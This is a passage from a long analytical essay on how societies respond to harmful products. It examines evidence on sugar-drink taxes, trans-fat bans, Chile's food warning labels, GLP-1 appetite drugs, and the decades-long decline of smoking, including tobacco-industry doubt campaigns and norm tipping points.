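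*The caloric and sugar content of beverages purchased at different store-types* reports that the decline continued in 2015 but leveled off in 2016. Households bought 37% less of the taxed drinks in 2016 than in 2012, but that comparison includes changes unrelated to the tax. Studies that compared purchases in the first few years with an estimate of what they would have been without the tax found a fall of 7.6%, according to *Comparison of Dietary Intake Before vs After Taxes on Sugar-Sweetened Beverages*.

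American cities set higher taxes, usually 1 to 2 cents per ounce. Kaplan and colleagues studied Boulder, Philadelphia, Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco, using checkout records from chain stores. They compared each city with a weighted average of untaxed areas that had similar populations and soda sales before the tax. In the two years after the taxes began, prices rose 33.1% more in the taxed cities than in the comparison areas, and purchases fell by 33.0%. Sellers passed on 92% of the tax.

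The size of that fall is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2% to 63.8%, and no single city's fall in purchases was statistically significant. Other data from Philadelphia suggest a smaller effect. *Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Association With Prices, Purchasing, and Individual-Level Substitution* followed 313,582 people with loyalty cards at a pharmacy chain and compared Philadelphia with Baltimore, which had no such tax. The chain passed on the whole tax, yet purchases fell by only 7.8%. People who buy a single drink while picking up a prescription may care less about its price than people who buy large amounts of soda at a supermarket.

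### How the UK levy changed the drinks

The UK government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018, giving manufacturers two years to change their recipes. The levy is 24 pence per liter on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters and 18 pence per liter on drinks with 5 to 8 grams. Drinks with less than 5 grams are exempt.

Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks before they owed any tax. Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children*, report that the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml fell from 49% in September 2015 to 15% in February 2019. The levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million the government had forecast, because so many drinks were no longer taxable. That shortfall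 was a success because the tax was meant to change recipes. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) reports that drinks within the levy's scope had 47% less sugar on average in 2024 than in 2015.

Price played a smaller part than in Mexico or the American cities. For drinks in the middle band, sellers passed on only about a third of the levy. *Breaking the obesity-cancer link* describes a study which found that, a year after the levy began, households were buying over a third less of the high-sugar drinks but the same total volume of soft drinks. Many people thus consumed less sugar without deciding to, which is an advantage over measures that depend on willpower.

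The bands also give manufacturers little reason to cut sugar much below a threshold. Cutting it from 5.0 grams to 4.9 saves a manufacturer 18 pence a liter, but cutting it further to 3 grams saves nothing more. As a result, many drinks contain just under 5 grams, and the government estimates that those with 4.5 to 4.9 grams make up 11% of sales. The threshold will therefore fall to 4.5 grams in January 2028. The government had proposed 4 grams, but manufacturers objected that customers would reject the taste. The government also decided to end the exemption for sweetened milk drinks.

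Ireland and Germany have adopted similar designs. *Ireland's sugar tax on soft drinks worked* (Walsh, 2026) describes research concluding that higher Irish rates could lead manufacturers to cut sugar further. Germany's government approved a draft tax with rates that rise with sugar content (Henry, 2026, *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks*). The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed the tax on November 27, 2026, and it will take effect in January 2028.

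### From sales to sugar to body weight

When sales of sugary drinks fall, people may still eat as much sugar overall, and even if they eat less, their weight may hardly change. A man who drinks a 330-milliliter can of cola every day gets 35 grams of sugar from it. If a tax reduces his purchases by 24%, he gets 8.4 grams less sugar a day from cola, or about 34 kilocalories. If he replaces half of those calories with other food, he consumes only 17 kilocalories a day less. By a common rule of thumb, an adult who permanently eats 24 kilocalories a day less ends up about a kilogram lighter after a few years. This man would lose about 0.7 kilograms, and most people would lose less because they drink less cola.

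Researchers can measure sales from checkout records, but to measure diets they usually rely on what people remember and admit. This matters for the results around Berkeley, California, the first American city to tax sugary drinks. *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption* reviews a study in which people in Berkeley reported drinking 21% less of these drinks after the tax, while people in comparison cities reported drinking 4% more. Another study in the same review found that households in Alameda County, which includes Berkeley, had increased their consumption compared with the rest of the country. Most of the county's residents live outside Berkeley, so that result is weak evidence about the tax itself.

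In the UK, total sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 30% between 2015 and 2018, but the government reports that adults and children over four still eat about twice as much sugar as it recommends. One business that responded to the government's consultation claimed that soft drinks supply only 6.3% of the sugar people eat. If that is right, people would still eat far more sugar than recommended even if soft drinks contained none.

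Rogers and colleagues used the heights and weights of English schoolchildren, which schools record for about a million pupils a year, to look for an effect on body weight. They projected forward the obesity trend from before the levy was announced and compared it with the actual figures in November 2019, 19 months after the levy began. Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than projected, a relative reduction of 8%. The difference was 2.4 points in schools in the poorest fifth of areas.

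Boys of the same age showed no overall difference, which is surprising because they drink more sugary drinks than girls and should have benefited more. Children aged 4 and 5 showed no overall change either. In all but the most deprived of the five groups of areas, obesity among these younger children was 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than predicted. The levy is very unlikely to have made them fatter, so the method evidently picks up other influences too, and these may also explain some of the girls' improvement.

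The predictions extended about two and a half years of data more than three and a half years ahead, without another country for comparison. Obesity among the older girls rose from an average of 17.3% before the announcement to 17.9% afterward, so the estimated benefit is a slower rise. But Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier study of a drinks tax that also found an effect in adolescent girls but not in boys, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. Most other studies of drinks taxes and children's weight have found no overall effect, or modest effects in particular groups.

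Tooth decay may be a better test of sugar taxes than weight, because sugar damages teeth directly and extra calories from other foods do not undo the benefit. The UK government cites research that found hospital admissions to remove children's decayed teeth fell 12% after the levy. The largest reduction was 28.6%, among children under five.

In the 2024–25 school year, 22.2% of English children aged 10 and 11 were obese. The rate among children aged 4 and 5 was 10.5%, the highest since measurements began in 2006–07, apart from the pandemic peak. The levy may have prevented some obesity, but it did not stop the overall rise.

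### What people buy instead

The best substitute for a taxed drink is water, which many Mexicans bought. Untaxed snacks are a poor substitute, and Mexico partly anticipated that people might switch to them. Along with the drinks tax, it introduced an 8% tax on nonessential foods with at least 275 kilocalories per 100 grams, such as chips, candy and ice cream. Purchases of the taxed foods fell by 6.0%. The UK government decided against similar taxes on food, citing the practical difficulty of encouraging manufacturers to reformulate so many products.

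Exemptions also steer people toward other sources of sugar. Pure orange juice contains nearly as much sugar as cola, but both the British levy and the German tax exempt it. FoodBev Media's *Germany approves sugar tax on drinks from 2028* (2026) reports that Germany will also exempt drinks made with non-sugar sweeteners, as Mexico did until 2026. Philadelphia also taxes diet soda, so its residents have less reason to switch to it.

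Some respondents to the British consultation worried that reformulation was exposing them to more artificial sweeteners. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against relying on sweeteners to control weight. But its evidence of long-term harm came mainly from observational studies, and people may choose diet drinks because they are already gaining weight. In short trials, people who switched from sugar to sweeteners lost a little weight. A diet cola may do less harm than the original, but it tastes as sweet, so it does nothing to reduce the appetite for intense sweetness.

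Shoppers can also avoid a city's tax by buying drinks outside the city. Roberto, Lawman and colleagues (2019) found that sales of taxed drinks at Philadelphia's chain stores fell by 51% in the tax's first year, but that extra sales in nearby Pennsylvania towns offset about a quarter of the fall. Kaplan and colleagues combined data from areas bordering all five of their cities and found no overall increase in sales there. They estimated a 2.4% fall, with an interval from −12.8% to 8.1%, so border shopping may be a problem in Philadelphia but not in general.

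Store owners seem to worry about losing customers to stores across the border. A study of Berkeley found that stores passed on only 43.1% of the tax on average, and passed on more the farther they were from a store selling untaxed drinks. For two-liter bottles, pass-through rose by 33.3% with each additional mile. Competition from across the border can thus weaken a local tax even if few customers leave, because stores keep their prices down to retain them.

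### How high should a soda tax be?

Opponents of soda taxes say that governments should not tell people what to drink, and that the taxes fall hardest on the poor, who drink the most soda. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, the economists Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky address both objections. They start from the standard principle of corrective taxes, that a product's price should include the harm its buyers cause to others. In their newspaper article *Cigarette tax saved millions of lives. A soda tax could too*, they estimate that one 12-ounce can of soda adds about 10 cents to medical bills that other people pay through insurance and public programs. That alone would justify a tax of about 0.8 cents per ounce.

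They then add the harm to themselves that buyers fail to consider, which economists call an internality. Suppose a woman pays a dollar for a can that she would value at only 90 cents if she understood its effects on her health and had perfect self-control. If a tax raises the price by 10 cents, she will buy only as many cans as she would have chosen with that knowledge and self-control. Adding the 10 cents of harm to others makes the ideal tax 20 cents a can, or about 1.7 cents per ounce. This invented figure lies within the range of 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce that Allcott and colleagues calculate for a nationwide American tax.

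This calculation counts only the mistakes of people who respond to the tax. If well-informed buyers cut down but those who misjudge soda keep buying as much as before, a higher price corrects very little.

The internality is also the weakest part of the estimate. Allcott and colleagues combined household purchase records with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control. If people with more of both buy less soda than otherwise similar people, the gap is an estimate of how much the others overbuy. But people who know more about nutrition may simply like soda less. Someone who doesn't trust the government to judge other people's mistakes can leave out the internality and still support a tax of about 0.8 cents per ounce because of the medical bills.

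Whether a soda tax is fair to the poor depends on its health benefits as well as its cost. Suppose a poor household buys 100 ounces of soda a week and a richer one buys 50. A tax of 1 cent per ounce costs them $52 and $26 a year, so the poor household pays a much larger share of its income. But it also gains more in health if it cuts down more or had misjudged soda's harm more. Allcott and colleagues show that greater concern for the poor can therefore justify a higher tax.

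The government can also give the money back. Dividing the $78 equally would still leave the poor household $13 worse off, so most of the money would have to go to poorer households or to services they use. The UK government said it would spend the levy's revenue on school sports and on breakfast and after-school clubs. Taxes that lead manufacturers to reformulate their drinks avoid much of the problem, because a household that buys the reformulated drink pays no tax.

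Conversable Economist's *The limited effects of taxes on sugar sweetened beverages* (2023) quotes an assessment that even taxes designed to be socially optimal are "mildly regressive at best". Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether the taxes improve health, and the evidence on body weight is too weak to show whether they do.

Allcott and colleagues calculate that a city's ideal tax could be as much as 60% lower than a national one, because people can shop outside the city. A tax that low would be 0.4 to 0.8 cents per ounce, less than the five cities charge. If Kaplan and colleagues are right that border shopping is rare, the case for such low city taxes is weaker.

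### Trans fats, an ingredient nobody missed

Manufacturers produced trans fats by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which made the oil solid and slow to spoil. Trans fats were cheap and useful for frying and baking, but they raised harmful cholesterol and lowered the protective kind. From 2003, Denmark limited them to 2% of the fat in food. New York City restricted them in restaurants from 2007. In 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to stop using partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of trans fats, by 2018.

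Angell, Cobb and colleagues (2012) collected lunch receipts from customers of New York fast-food chains before and after the city's trans fat rule. The average purchase contained 2.9 grams of trans fat in 2007 and 0.5 grams in 2009. Saturated fat, a possible replacement that is also bad for the heart, rose by only about half a gram. Customers in poor neighborhoods benefited as much as those in rich ones.

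The health effects appeared within a few years. Brandt, Myerson and colleagues (2017) compared urban counties in New York State with and without trans fat restrictions. Three or more years after the restrictions began, hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke had fallen 6.2% further in the counties that had them. The counties may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what researchers knew about the effect of trans fats on cholesterol.

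This near-complete ban on trans fats had none of Prohibition's problems. Nobody craved trans fats, and a doughnut fried in another oil tastes much the same, so there was no demand for smugglers to meet. Sugar is different because people want the sweetness itself. A government can quietly remove a harmful ingredient if the product remains as attractive without it, but this does little to reduce overeating because the food is just as tempting as before.

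### Chile's black labels

Chile has gone further than most countries in regulating food as a whole. Since June 2016, packaged foods and drinks that exceed limits for sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories have had to carry black octagonal warnings on the front. Schools may not sell these products, and companies may not advertise them to children under 14 or use cartoon characters on the packages. The government tightened the limits in stages, in 2018 and 2019, which gave manufacturers time to change their recipes.

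Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling, marketing, and sales in schools*, followed the purchases of about 2,400 urban households. They compared purchases up to the end of 2017 with what households would have bought if earlier trends had continued. Households bought 23.8% fewer calories from products that qualified for a warning, or about 49 kilocalories less per person a day. They bought more of other products, which offset about two thirds of this reduction, so total purchases fell by only 16 kilocalories per person a day, or 3.5%. The sugar in all purchases fell by about 10%, so the quality of the food people bought improved more than the quantity changed.

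Some of this substitution came from reformulation. If a maker cut a cereal's sugar enough to avoid a warning, the cereal changed category even if the same families kept buying it. The study had no comparison country and could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the advertising limits, since both began on the same day. It also measured purchases, not weight, so like the research on sugar taxes, it does not show whether people's weight changed.

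A tax on a sugary yogurt looks like any other price increase, but parents can learn from a black octagon warning label that a yogurt they thought was healthy is not. Warnings may therefore be most useful on products that people think are healthy, rather than on products like chocolate, which people already know are unhealthy.

### Americans turned away from soda first

Americans began cutting back on sugary drinks well before the first city tax on them took effect, in Berkeley in 2015. Bleich, Vercammen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in Beverage Consumption among Children and Adults, 2003–2014*, used national surveys in which people reported what they had drunk the day before. The share of children and teenagers who had drunk a sugary beverage fell from 79.7% in 2003–04 to 60.7% in 2013–14, and the share of adults fell from 61.5% to 50.0%.

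This order of events fits Graham's view that customs change before laws do, but custom was not the only thing that changed. During those years, schools removed soda machines, health departments campaigned against sugary drinks, and companies sold far more bottled water. People may also have become more reluctant to admit to drinking soda, which would exaggerate the decline in surveys, though industry sales fell as well.

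Americans did not get thinner as they drank less soda. In the national survey that weighs and measures people, 30.5% of adults were obese in 1999–2000 and 42.4% in 2017–18. Obesity might have risen even more if people had kept drinking as much soda. Still, a society can turn against one superstimulus while its members keep gaining weight from others.

Concern has since widened to ultra-processed foods, industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals that are made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Colombia began taxing many of these products in 2023. In 2025 California passed a law to phase the most harmful ones out of school meals by 2035, and the French government has proposed extending its tax on sugary drinks to processed foods, according to FoodBev Media.

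Eating habits have changed less than opinion has. The CDC estimates that American adults got 53% of their calories from ultra-processed food in 2021–23, compared with about 56% in 2017–18. A norm against these foods is harder to establish than one against smoking. Cigarettes are easy to recognize, but shoppers often can't tell which bread counts as ultra-processed, and experts disagree about whether every product in the category is harmful. Eating these foods also doesn't expose bystanders to harm as smoking does, so people have less reason to object to it.

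### Drugs that reduce appetite

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, have produced far more weight loss than any sugar tax. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, so people feel full sooner and think about food less. In a trial of 1,961 adults with obesity or excess weight, Wilding and colleagues (2021) found that those who took semaglutide lost 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those who took a placebo.

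The share of American adults taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in mid-2026, according to Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026). *Use of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Medications and Modified Medication Use Among Adults* (Pierce, Balasuriya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a federal survey from July and August 2025, in which 9.8% of adults had taken one of these drugs in the past year, for diabetes or weight loss. Use may have risen since then.

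At the same time, the adult obesity rate in Gallup's surveys fell from a record 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026. The drugs could account for the whole decline if about 28% of current users had been obese and no longer were, since 28% of 11% is 3.1 percentage points. That is plausible because a person with a body mass index (BMI) of 33 who loses 15% of their weight drops to 28, below the obesity threshold of 30. With the same percentage loss, a person who starts at 40 drops to 34 and still counts as obese, so the obesity rate doesn't reflect all of the benefit.

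The difference between women and men also suggests that the drugs are reducing obesity. In an earlier survey, Gallup found that obesity had fallen by 3.5 percentage points among women between 2022 and 2025 but by 2.3 among men, and women are more likely to take the drugs. However, Gallup relies on self-reported heights and weights, and many people understate their weight or overstate their height. Measured data take longer to arrive. Tsai's *NCHS Releases Updates to Obesity Estimates* gives a rate of 40.3% for August 2021 to August 2023, before most of the growth in drug use.

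Taxes and labels are limited because people can replace one product with another, such as soda with cookies. GLP-1 drugs avoid this problem by reducing hunger, so people do not need a separate defense against each product. The drugs also work for people who have tried willpower and failed.

The main weakness of GLP-1 drugs is that most people stop taking them. *Adherence and Persistence with GLP-1-Based Therapies* cites an American study in which 64.8% of patients treated for obesity stopped within a year. A pharmacy benefits company's data on commercially insured patients showed that only 8.1% were still taking the drugs after three years. Appetite returns when treatment ends, and participants in a follow-up of the semaglutide trial regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping.

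Cost and supply explain part of this. In the federal survey, 44% of users had not taken the drugs as prescribed, most often because they skipped doses. Of those, 38% mentioned cost and 36% availability. Only 2.7% of uninsured adults had used the drugs, compared with 10.6% of those with private insurance. Even among people with severe obesity, about three quarters had not taken one in the past year. Cheaper drugs would help, but about 12% of users had cut down or stopped because of side effects or symptoms.

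A more basic objection is that the drugs treat people without changing the products. A child who grows up surrounded by cheap, engineered food may develop her parents' eating habits and excess weight, and then need the same drug, perhaps for life. Companies can also keep selling as before to everyone not taking the drugs. If governments see obesity as a problem for doctors, they may lose interest in taxes and food rules that would protect children before they gain weight.

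But the drugs can change what companies sell by changing what customers want. Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler found in *The No-Hunger Games* that households cut their grocery spending by about 5% within six months of a member starting a GLP-1 drug, with some of the largest cuts in chips and sweet baked goods. Food companies have responded with small, high-protein meals for people on the drugs. Companies could also look for flavors and textures that still appeal to people with suppressed appetites, and any that did would tempt everyone else even more.

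## How long did these defenses take, and why?

American cigarette consumption took about 80 years to halve after smoking became common. More than half of that time passed before the government accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, largely because the disease takes decades to appear. During the rest, nearly everyone had heard the warning, but many smokers were addicted and the tobacco companies were still disputing the evidence. Trans fat, by contrast, largely disappeared from New York's fast food within two years of a rule against it.

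### Five stages, four products

The response lag has several parts. After a product is widely adopted, someone has to notice the harm, authorities have to accept that the product causes it, and someone has to introduce a measure that works. The last stage in the table is the halving of use, because a smaller fall is easy to confuse with a temporary dip. Asterisks mark dates that are a matter of judgment.

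| Stage | Alcohol (US) | Cigarettes (US) | Sugary drinks (US) | Trans fat (New York City) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption | before 1770* | about 1920* | 1970s* | 1950s* |
| Visible harm | 1784* | 1930s* | 1990s* | 1990* |
| Accepted cause | 1820s* | 1964 | 2000s* | 2003* |
| First effective measure | 1826* | 1968* | 2015* | 2007 |
| Use halved | about 1840* | about 2000 | not by 2014 | by 2009 |
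| Years from adoption to halving | 70 or more | about 80 | at least 35 | about 55 |
| Years from measure to halving | about 14 | about 32 | unknown | 2 |

The early dates depend heavily on judgment, as with cigarettes. *Maintaining momentum* dates industrial production to the 1880s, when an automatic rolling machine came into use. But according to *The 500-year Cultural & Economic Trajectory of Tobacco*, tobacco use rose sharply after 1914, and cigarettes grew from only 2% of tobacco sales in 1900 to more than 80% by 1950, so a date around 1920 is a compromise.

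The first effective measure is even harder to date. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) counts 15 states that banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes in the first two decades of the twentieth century, but consumption kept rising. West (2006), in *Tobacco control*, says no government took serious action until the 1970s. The table uses 1968, when American broadcasters were carrying anti-smoking messages. The halving of consumption is easier to date, because the CDC puts the 1998 figure at 2,261 cigarettes per adult, 52% of the 1963 peak.

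For alcohol, the table uses 1784, the year of Benjamin Rush's pamphlet on spirits, though people had always been able to see drunkenness. The harm from trans fat was invisible, and the table dates the evidence of harm from a 1990 Dutch feeding trial by Mensink and Katan, which found that trans fat raised harmful cholesterol. It dates acceptance from the FDA's 2003 order to list trans fat on food labels. The sugary drinks column is the least certain because Americans had begun to drink less soda before any city taxed it.

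All four products were common for decades before their use halved, if it halved at all. The time from the first effective measure to the halving varied much more, from two years for trans fat to about 32 for cigarettes. Graham's estimate of 100 years for smoking is about right if we count from the cigarette's first spread, but only about 35 of those years came after the 1964 report.

### How fast smoking spread and receded

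Between 1900 and 1963, consumption rose from 54 to 4,345 cigarettes per adult, doubling about every 10 years on average. The share of adults who smoke then fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, halving about every 27 years on average, according to preliminary figures in *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026).

These figures compare cigarettes smoked with people who smoke, but the contrast holds if we use consumption for both. By 2012 Americans smoked roughly 1,200 cigarettes per adult a year, which implies that consumption had halved about every 26 years since its peak, so it rose more than twice as fast as it fell.

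In absolute numbers, however, the rise and fall were about equally fast. Consumption rose by an average of 68 cigarettes per adult each year until 1963, then fell by about 64 a year until 2012. It doubled quickly at first because it started from a tiny number. Many of the new cigarette smokers had already used other kinds of tobacco, so nicotine use grew much less than 80-fold.

The doubling time still matters to anyone hoping to stop a product early. If use doubles every 10 years, it grows eightfold during a 30-year dispute over the product's safety.

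The half-life of 27 years is an average over two periods. It was about 41 years between 1965 and 1997 and about 19 between 1997 and 2025, yet prevalence fell by about 0.55 percentage points a year in both. The same yearly drop is a larger proportion of a lower prevalence, so the shorter half-life does not show that more people were giving up smoking each year.

### The four-stage model

In 1994 López, Collishaw and Piha, three experts working with the World Health Organization, proposed a general timetable for smoking. *A Descriptive Model of the Cigarette Epidemic in Developed Countries* divides a century of smoking into four stages of about 25 years each.

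In stage I, smoking spreads to about 15% of men, few women smoke, and deaths from smoking are not yet evident. In stage II, smoking among men peaks at 60% or more, women take it up in large numbers, and men's deaths from smoking begin to rise. In stage III, smoking among men falls to about 40%, people learn of the danger, and smoking starts to seem abnormal. But smoking causes a growing share of men's deaths, reaching 30% by the end of the stage. In stage IV, smoking continues to decline, and men's deaths from smoking slowly begin to fall while women's are still rising.

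Lung cancer deaths can increase for years while smoking declines, because they depend mostly on how much people smoked in the past. A government that judged its tobacco policy by these deaths could conclude that the policy was failing even though it had begun to work.

In 2012 Peto, López and others revisited the model and found that it still described many rich countries reasonably well, although smoking there had fallen more slowly than predicted. They recommended describing men's and women's smoking separately. Khlat, Pampel and colleagues explain in *Disadvantaged Social Groups and the Cigarette Epidemic* (2016) that the delay between men's and women's adoption of cigarettes varied too much for one timetable to fit both.

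A more basic criticism is that the model generalizes from very few countries. *Modernisation, smoking and chronic disease* (Reubi, 2016) traces the model mainly to data from the United States and Britain, and objects to its assumption that poorer countries will follow the same path as they develop. *The model multiple* (Fraser, Reubi and Cochrane, 2024) also names Australia and Finland as sources, but they were rich countries too.

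African data contradict the model's forecast. López and colleagues placed most of sub-Saharan Africa in stage I in the early 1990s, which implied that smoking among men would rise from about 15% to 65% over roughly 30 years. But Fraser and colleagues cite World Health Organization estimates that the rate fell from 40% in the late 1970s to 25% in the late 1990s and 17% in the late 2010s. Women in most developing countries also did not take up smoking as the model predicted.

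Singapore also departed from the timetable. In the 1970s, when about 42% of its men and 10% of its women smoked, the government adopted tobacco controls from Europe and North America. Twenty years later the figures were 33% and 3%, whereas the model would have predicted 60% and 40%. Reubi describes this as moving through the middle stages two to three times faster than normal. But smoking among men fell slowly, and at that rate would take almost 60 years to halve, so Singapore mainly succeeded in avoiding the expected peak. It could act early because other countries had already established that smoking kills.

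### A disease that took decades to appear

When Alton Ochsner was a medical student in 1910, his teachers called him to see the autopsy of a lung cancer patient because such cases were so rare. In 1990, 27 years after cigarette consumption peaked, the lung cancer death rate among American men was about 15 times what it had been in 1930. A doctor in 1930 would therefore have met many smokers but very few with lung cancer.

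Isaac Adler suggested a link between cigarettes and lung cancer as early as 1912, but there were other plausible explanations, including road tar, car exhaust and better diagnosis. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes German studies from 1939 and 1943 in which most lung cancer patients had smoked. Researchers writing in English rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war. Five studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared within nine months in 1950. The epidemiologist Thun argues that the two largest should have prompted a much stronger and faster response.

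Some of the caution was reasonable. In the 1950 studies, researchers asked people who already had cancer about their past smoking, and critics questioned that method. To answer them, researchers had to record the habits of healthy people and wait for some to die. The American Cancer Society did this with 180,000 older men and announced in June 1954 that heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers. British researchers reported similar findings that year.

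The 1964 committee also had to explain when a statistical association is good evidence of a cause. It used five criteria: the association should be strong, consistent across studies, specific to the disease, and coherent with other knowledge, and the suspected cause should come before the disease. Researchers studying later products could start from these criteria, so this step need not take as long again.

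### Doubt and revenue

In 1954, 82% to 90% of Americans told Gallup they had heard of reports linking smoking to lung cancer, so ignorance of the research does not explain why Americans kept smoking in the 1950s. People can hear about a finding without believing it, and the tobacco companies gave them reasons to doubt this one.

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately altering and misrepresenting facts and evidence to promote an agenda. In December 1953, executives of the major American tobacco companies met and agreed on a joint strategy with the help of the firm Hill & Knowlton. They founded a research committee and published a "Frank Statement" nationwide, declaring their commitment to public health. The committee's first head, the scientist Clarence Cook Little, publicly questioned the evidence against smoking. For decades the industry also funded research to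 divert attention from cigarettes.

The sugar industry had already tried part of this strategy. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that sugar companies set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research supporting their position. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes the tobacco companies' methods as a playbook that others later adopted.

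Nobody knows how many years this campaign added to the response lag, but there is an estimate for one episode. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris designed political and administrative tactics that delayed an Environmental Protection Agency risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues reviewed the objections to the research linking smoking to lung cancer and found the evidence for the link overwhelming. They argued that people would have accepted the evidence as beyond dispute if it had concerned a new substance, without hundreds of millions of addicted users or a large industry skilled in persuasion. On this view, smokers were an obstacle too, since they had their own reasons to hope the research was wrong.

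Berridge's *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* explains that British tobacco companies relied on close relations with the government rather than on public relations. The health ministry accepted the evidence in 1957, seven years before the American committee's report, and the government banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, six years before the United States did. But health warnings did not appear on British packs until 1971. If public relations had caused most of the American delay, Britain should have been further ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because the British companies had influence through their ties to the government.

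Berridge also criticizes histories that divide the participants into heroes and villains. British politicians worried that the evidence was unsettled, that a campaign against smoking would increase pressure to act on air pollution, and that voters would resent interference with a popular habit.

They also worried about revenue. According to The Atlantic Monthly, British tobacco taxes brought in about enough to run the entire National Health Service. In April 1962 Selwyn Lloyd, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, declined to raise these taxes sharply.

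But revenue cannot fully explain that decision, because a higher tax would probably have raised more money. If tax makes up half the price of a pack and the price elasticity is −0.4, in line with the CDC's estimate, a tax increase that raises the price by 10% reduces sales by 4% but increases revenue by about 15%. A government that depends on this revenue therefore has a reason to fear the end of smoking, but not to keep the tax low. Lloyd's stated objection was that many people of limited means would no longer be able to afford even moderate smoking.

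### When norms tip

A norm can survive after many people have privately stopped believing in it, because each person expects to be worse off if they break it alone. The tipping point comes when enough others have changed that following the old norm leaves a person worse off than breaking it.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the researchers paired people at random within their group and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. People saw only their own partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

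When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. At 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched, and at 31% they all did. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

A simple model shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners and use the name that most of them used. If 20% of the group uses the new name, the chance that at least 7 of 12 random partners used it is about 0.4%. That chance rises to 1.4% at 25% and 3.9% at 30%, so each person who switches makes others slightly more likely to switch. Converts accumulate only above the tipping point, because below it they switch back before they can persuade many others.

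Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal, and earlier researchers had proposed thresholds from 10% to 40%. Their participants also had no attachment to the old name. Smokers may agree that smoking is antisocial and still be unable to stop, and they get their nicotine whether or not anyone else smokes.

Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn caution in *Norm Dynamics* (2023) that a rapid change need not involve a tipping point. New habits often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as people learn from each other. American smoking rates show no obvious tipping point, since the average yearly fall was the same before and after 1997. Attitudes toward smoking may have tipped while behavior followed gradually.

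Gelfand and colleagues also describe what affects how fast norms change. An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues found that people overestimate how much they would lose by departing from a norm, which delays change, and that norms change more easily in small communities where people quickly see what others are doing. This may be one reason local temperance societies worked so fast. Laws can speed up a change in norms or provoke a backlash, and researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.

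### Generations and education

After a norm changes, most people who formed their habits under the old one are still alive. If adults live for about 60 years after turning 18, new adults replace roughly one-sixtieth of the adult population each year. If no more young people started smoking but no current smoker quit, prevalence would halve in about 30 years, or somewhat sooner because smokers die younger.

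That is close to the actual half-life of 27 years, but partly by coincidence, since many young Americans kept taking up smoking while many older smokers quit. The calculation still helps explain why habits can spread faster than they recede. A 40-year-old can take up a new product in a day, but if a society relies on young people not starting, the decline takes a generation.

The national average also combines groups that differed widely. Educated people were generally the first to take up cigarettes and the first to give them up. Khlat and colleagues compared the most and least educated fifths of people in France and the United States, using 2010 surveys of more than 20,000 people in each country. They used the ages at which people said they had started and stopped smoking to reconstruct how many people aged 30 to 34 smoked in each year from 1970 to 2005.

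In the United States, smoking declined at a similar pace in both groups, so the gap stayed about the same in percentage points. Among the least educated, the decline stalled after 2000. In France, smoking among the least educated rose, reaching around 60% of men and nearly 50% of women by 2005. The method leaves out smokers who died before 2010, so it probably understates smoking in the earlier years, especially in the groups that smoked most, and may exaggerate the French increase.

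Khlat and colleagues argue that imitation spreads smoking better than it spreads quitting, because quitting means overcoming an addiction. That is harder for people who use cigarettes to cope with stressful lives and have little help. Other researchers have proposed adding a fifth stage to the model, in which smoking persists among the disadvantaged. Khlat and colleagues would instead give each education group its own timetable.

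In 2024, Americans whose highest qualification was a GED were still more likely to smoke than the average adult had been in 1997, so this relatively disadvantaged group was more than 27 years behind the national average.

### Why trans fat went faster

The rules on trans fat followed the evidence more slowly than their reputation suggests. Denmark set its limit 13 years after the Dutch trial, and New York set its own after 17. By comparison, the anti-smoking messages of 1968 came 18 years after the 1950 cancer studies. The big difference came afterward, when trans fat in New York's fast-food lunches fell by more than 80% in two years.

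Quick measurement helped researchers gather evidence and regulators enforce the rules. Volunteers in the Dutch trial spent only three weeks on each diet, and researchers could measure the effect with a blood test. Inspectors could check which oil a restaurant used. Cholesterol is a stand-in for heart disease, so regulators who acted on it took some risk of being wrong. Measurement can also get worse. CIDRAP (2026) reported in March that routine federal reporting of adult smoking had been interrupted, although new figures came out in May.

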